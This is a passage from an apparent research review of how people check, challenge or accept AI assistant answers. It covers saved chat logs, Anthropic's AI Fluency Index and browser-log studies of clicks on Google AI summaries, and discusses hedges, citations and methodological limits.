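Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 pairs of answers and replies from 98,007 conversations in two collections of saved chats. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from April 2023 to October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded, and the study used American conversations in English up to July 2025.

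### Checks and challenges in saved chats

A language model read each answer, the reply and some of the earlier conversation. It first identified pairs in which the answer made a claim or recommendation that someone could check and the reply engaged with it. There were 368,644 such pairs (75.3%), and the model labeled each reply as accepting, checking or challenging. A reply counts as challenging if the user asks for a source and also says the answer is wrong, and as accepting if the user asks how to carry out the next step.

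Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers, with a higher rate in ShareChat (30.3%) than in WildChat (25.2%). These figures are approximate because a human reviewer disagreed with 19% of a sample of the "accepting" labels, and some of those replies may have been checks or challenges. The figures also include challenges, so they don't measure checking alone.

Biswas and Lin then examined how eleven features of an answer, such as hedges and links, related to the user's reply. They fitted a separate statistical model for each feature, controlling for the topic and purpose of the first message, the answer's position in the conversation, its length, the AI system that wrote it, and whether the researchers had shortened the text before labeling it. Because length was only a control, they don't report whether users checked longer answers more or less.

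The results are relative risk ratios, which compare how often users check an answer with how often they accept it. The ratios for hedges are 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging. If users checked 15 plain answers and challenged 20 for every 100 they accepted, they would check 16.5 hedged answers and challenge 20.8 for every 100 they accepted. They would therefore check 11.1% of all plain answers and 12.0% of all hedged ones.

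The table gives the ratios for eight of the features, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.04 (1.01–1.07) |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (0.84–1.11) | 1.08 (1.05–1.11) |
| Appeal to research, experts or another authority | 1.18 (1.04–1.35) | 1.07 (1.04–1.10) |
| Suggestion to check the answer | 1.23 (1.18–1.28) | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) |
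| Disclaimer | 1.47 (1.33–1.64) | 1.67 (1.51–1.84) |
| Refusal | 1.83 (1.59–2.10) | 2.09 (1.82–2.39) |
| Visible reasoning | 1.21 (0.90–1.63) | 1.28 (1.24–1.33) |
| Web address (looser controls) | 1.73 (1.51–1.99) | 1.86 (1.68–2.07) |

Most features that went with more checking also went with more challenging. The two ratios differed significantly only for hedges, where the difference was just 6%.

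The link between hedges and checking is weak compared with the rise in reported searches in the medical experiment. One reason may be that the researchers found hedges by matching lists of phrases, so a "may be" in a minor detail counted as much as an opening "I'm not sure". A reviewer also judged that only 72% of about 20 flagged answers contained a hedge. Both problems would make the effect of a clear hedge look smaller than it is.

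Refusals had the highest ratios. People who reply to a refusal may be trying to get the assistant to help, so their replies are weak evidence that they doubt the facts in an answer.

People also checked and challenged answers with web addresses more often, but the size of this association is uncertain. Too few answers contained an address for the main model to estimate the ratio for checking, so the researchers replaced the controls for each AI model version with broader controls for each platform. In ShareChat alone, with controls for each model version, the ratio for checking was 1.15, and its interval included 1.

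The ratio could also arise because checking leads to links. A user may ask for a source, receive a link and then ask another question about it. Users checked 21.9% of the time right after a check, compared with 8.2% right after accepting an answer. The model didn't control for the user's previous reply, so links could be associated with more checking even if they never prompted any.

### Confident wording

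The main results give little support to the claim that people check confident answers less. The ratio for checking was 0.96, but the data are compatible with anything from a 16% reduction to an 11% increase. Users challenged confidently worded answers slightly more often.

An exploratory analysis of WildChat fits the claim better. Biswas and Lin analyzed 11 models separately and found that confident wording was associated with less checking and challenging in six of them and with more in none. The two analyses may differ because people in ShareChat responded differently to confident wording.

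Assistants may also sound confident mainly when a question is easy. Users would then have less reason to check, whatever the tone. The researchers controlled for the general topic, such as writing or technical help, but two questions on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty.

Users challenged answers with visible reasoning more often than answers without it in ShareChat (a ratio of 1.50), but less often in WildChat (0.86). The two collections contain different systems, users and types of saved text, so either figure alone could give a misleading idea of how people respond to reasoning.

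### The task and the conversation

The association between hedges and checking also depends on the task. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, the ratio for checking was 26% higher than the ratio for challenging, mostly because users challenged hedged answers less. Checking was 1.3 percentage points more common after hedged answers and challenging was 2.85 points less common, so users questioned hedged answers slightly less overall.

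People with a technical problem can often try the suggested fix. If the assistant says a setting might be the cause and it isn't, the user may ask for another idea instead of saying the assistant was wrong. The records don't show whether this explains the result.

Biswas and Lin compared the importance of answers and tasks by testing how well each predicted replies in conversations the statistical model had not seen. They used a measure called AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random reply with a given label higher than a random reply without it, averaged over the three labels. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

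The eleven answer features scored 0.551. The topic and purpose of the first message, together with the answer's position in the conversation, scored 0.592. Combining the two sets raised the score to 0.603, and adding the AI system, the answer's length and the shortening of the text raised it to 0.621. Topic, purpose and position predicted replies better than the answer's features did, but neither set predicted them well.

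These scores may understate how much the answer affects checking, because the eleven features leave out whether it was wrong, whether it seemed implausible to the user and what the user would lose by acting on it. Survey respondents often give the last two as reasons for checking. Mistakes in labeling would also lower every score.

Users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers in a tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five suitable replies. This group included 14.0% of the technical conversations, 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing.

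Still, differences between conversations explained only about 21% of the variation in whether users checked or challenged an answer. The browser-log experiment found much larger differences between people, perhaps partly because its six questions were so similar. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because they use different statistical scales and one compares conversations while the other compares people.

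The chats also provide a rough test of whether people become more suspicious after questioning an answer. Users checked 13.6 percentage points more often after a check than after accepting an answer. When the researchers shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, 10.8 points of this difference remained. Most of the difference therefore exists because some conversations contain more checks throughout, and only about 2.8 points depend on the order. Checking one answer seems to lead to few further checks, although the records don't show which checks found a mistake.

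Users sometimes questioned a newer model more than an older one. In WildChat, they checked or challenged 20.1% of answers from a version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of answers from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with the prediction that people check less as assistants improve. But people may have given the newer model harder tasks, and the two models may have had different users.

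### How often answers contain hedges and links

A cue such as a hedge can influence checking only if users see it, and hedges are common in saved chats. Biswas and Lin detected them in 62% of Grok's answers. Among the ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat that named the model, hedges appeared in 46.7% of answers from reasoning models and 37.1% from other models. These percentages include mild hedges anywhere in an answer, so they don't show how often an assistant openly doubts its main claim.

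Phrase matching flagged about 31.9% of answers as referring to research, experts or another authority, while only 1.33% of answers contained a web address. Some answers were flagged by mistake. If the reviewer's small sample is representative, about 21% of answers really appealed to an authority, which is still 16 times the share with a web address. Answers containing phrases such as "research shows" were hardly more likely than others to include a link.

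Users probably saw more links than these records contain. Only 0.5% of the saved Perplexity answers had a web address in the text, but Perplexity stores its sources separately. Even counting those, the researchers found no sources for 39.8% of the Perplexity answers that used citation-like wording. The saved ChatGPT and Gemini conversations have no comparable record of sources, so they don't show how many links users saw.

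Assistants that search the web now cite sources regularly. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports an average of 1 to 8 citations per answer, depending on the platform and setting. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, only 7.3% of answers from consumer products had no citation. The share was 19.8% through the companies' APIs, partly because one model often answered without searching.

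Searching the web may also change how certain an AI's answer sounds. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real Google queries to GPT-4o mini with and without web search. They also collected Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on many of its search pages. They counted tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") and words that express certainty ("always", "never"). The last row of the table is a rough estimate from the published averages.

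| | GPT-4o mini without search | GPT-4o mini with search | Google AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words (share of all words) | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Certainty words (share of all words) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 |
| Tentative words per answer | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Compared with the answers written without search, the share of tentative words was 40% lower when GPT-4o mini searched and 60% lower in Google's summaries. The share of certainty words was also lower, by 30% and 50%, which conflicts with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that search removes hedges while preserving confident language. Tentative words fell more, though, so both kinds of search-based answer had 0.49 certainty words for each tentative word, up from 0.39 without search.

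With search, GPT-4o mini also wrote longer answers, so the average answer contained about as many tentative words as without search, but spread through more text. Google's summaries had fewer tentative words, both per answer and relative to length. However, Google produced a summary for only 57.8% of the queries, so part of the difference may come from which queries received one.

A search can settle a question that the model was unsure about, so less hedging isn't necessarily misleading. But a search-based answer can be wrong. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 audit in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of AI search engines' statements. They did not measure how readers respond. If people check hedged answers more, they get less warning when a wrong answer has no hedge, though the links beside it make it easier to check.

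### Finished documents, code and tools

Assistants also produce things that look finished, such as reports and working apps. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people respond to these in 9,830 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The conversations came from one week in January 2026, and all had several exchanges. A version of Claude recorded whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours at least once, including checking facts, questioning Claude's reasoning and pointing out missing context.

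Claude produced a document, code, an interactive tool or a similar output in 1,209 of the conversations. In these, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in the other conversations, 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning, and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context. But they were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format.

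How much these drops matter depends on how common the behaviours usually are. A drop of 3.7 points would remove more than a third of checks if the usual rate were 10%, but less than a tenth if it were 40%.

We can estimate the usual rates of the other two behaviours from Anthropic's comparison of conversations in which users refined Claude's work with those in which they didn't. Users who refined it were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and about four times as likely to identify missing context. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the differences as 14.7 and 17.1 percentage points. Together, these ratios and differences imply the rates below.

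| | All conversations | No finished output | Finished output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 16% | 16% | 13% |
| Identified missing context | 20% | 21% | 16% |

In conversations with finished outputs, people did about a fifth less questioning and paid about a quarter less attention to missing context. With this many conversations, chance is unlikely to explain either difference.

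The differences might have been larger if users had refined Claude's work equally often with and without a finished output. They refined it 9.7 percentage points more often when Claude produced a finished output, and questioning was more common in conversations with refinement. By a rough calculation, the extra refinement alone should have raised questioning by 1.4 points, but questioning was 3.1 points lower.

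Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question work that looks complete, which is close to the claim that polish reduces checking. It also offers two other explanations. Facts may matter less in these tasks, since someone designing a web page may care more about how it looks and works. Users may also test the output outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

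Testing outside the conversation could explain much of the difference for code. A programmer who runs a script and sees it fail has checked it without asking Claude anything. This explanation is weaker for a report full of factual claims, because a wrong date doesn't cause a visible failure. Separate figures for code and documents would help test this, but Anthropic's comparison combines all kinds of output.

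The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of polish, because a finished report differs from an ordinary reply in purpose and length as well as appearance, and an ordinary reply can be polished too. The comparison doesn't show whether users overlooked more errors, either.

### Clicks on search pages

Browser logs can record activity that chat records miss, such as visits to other websites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Of these searches, 18% produced an AI summary. Although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources, people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

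When there was a summary, people also clicked on ordinary search results less often and ended their browsing more often. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same data and found that these differences remained after they accounted for each person's habits and for the length and wording of the search. The drop in clicks was smaller for longer searches. The researchers stress that they can't show the summaries caused the differences.

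The 1% figure may be slightly too low. The researchers counted clicks only on the first three sources in each summary, and they collected the summaries in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. But the true figure would have to be many times higher for opening a cited source to be common.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, provide stronger evidence about cause. In January and February 2026, they had 1,065 American users install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group of 374, the extension removed the AI summaries from Google and moved the other results up. Another 396 used Google as normal, and the rest used Google's conversational search. Over 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure if there had been one.

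The table includes only searches for which Google would have shown a summary in the second study, but all searches in the first.

| | With AI summary | Without AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Pew Research Center** | | |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source in the summary | 1% | — |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| **Agarwal and Sen** | | |
| Clicks on outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
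| Searches with no click on an outside website | 72% | 54% |

Removing the summaries increased clicks on outside websites by about 60%. For searches that wouldn't have produced a summary anyway, the two groups clicked about equally often, which makes it more likely that the summaries caused the difference.

The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where people clicked 0.32 times per search with the summary and 0.60 times without it. Summaries lower down made no difference. But Google decides where to place each summary, so the position may matter less than the kinds of searches for which Google puts one at the top.

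With a summary, 18 fewer searches in every 100 led to an outside website. Not all of those visits would have been checks, because people without a summary open pages to find an answer, as people without AI did in the medical experiment. Still, people may have relied on the summary in those cases instead of reading a source themselves. The two groups made about the same number of searches, so people with summaries didn't make up for the lost visits by searching more.

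People who still opened a page may have been checking the summary, or they may have wanted to read more, buy something or reach a website they already had in mind. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked spent about as long on the websites whether or not they had seen summaries, and that sources cited in the summaries received only about 8% of all clicks. If "all clicks" means clicks from searches with a summary, cited sources received about three clicks per 100 searches, which is more than Pew found but still few.

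A survey after the experiment found no difference between the groups in how easy people thought it was to find information or how good they thought the results were. But people can be satisfied with a wrong summary if they never discover the mistake, so these ratings don't show whether visiting fewer sources left more errors uncaught.

### Missing checks, unknown errors and uncertain causes

Chat records can understate the effect of a cue that leads people to check answers outside the chat. Suppose users see 1,000 plain answers and 1,000 hedged ones. They check 100 of the plain answers within the chat and another 100 by searching the web. They check 110 of the hedged answers within the chat and another 200 by searching the web. Users therefore check 55% more of the hedged answers (310 versus 200), but the chat records show only a 10% difference (110 versus 100). The small association Biswas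 and Lin found between hedges and checking could likewise hide a larger effect on searches outside the chat.

Browser logs record some of those searches but not what the person was thinking. Someone who reads a summary and leaves Google may have accepted it, lost interest or asked a colleague. Chapekis and colleagues counted a browsing session as over once the user had left the browser for five seconds.

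None of these studies recorded whether each answer was right, so they can't show whether people questioned wrong answers more often than right ones. A user's correction counts as a challenge whether it is right or wrong, so the number of challenges doesn't show this either. Independent experts could judge a random sample of the saved answers, but they still wouldn't know which ones users had checked elsewhere.

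The cause of a difference in checking is also uncertain when the cue wasn't assigned at random. Suppose hedges have no effect on checking, but assistants hedge 60% of their answers to hard questions and 20% of their answers to easy ones. Users check 20% of the answers to hard questions and 10% of the answers to easy ones, with or without a hedge. If there are equal numbers of hard and easy questions, users will check 17.5% of the hedged answers and 13.3% of the plain ones. This gap is larger than the one Biswas and Lin found, but it comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions. A browser extension like the one Agarwal and Sen used could avoid this problem by adding or removing hedges at random in real answers.

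The choice of conversations can distort the results too. People may share a chat because the assistant did something impressive or made a ridiculous mistake, and neither kind is typical. This could be one reason users questioned more answers in ShareChat than in WildChat. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out people who asked one question and then either trusted the answer or checked it elsewhere.
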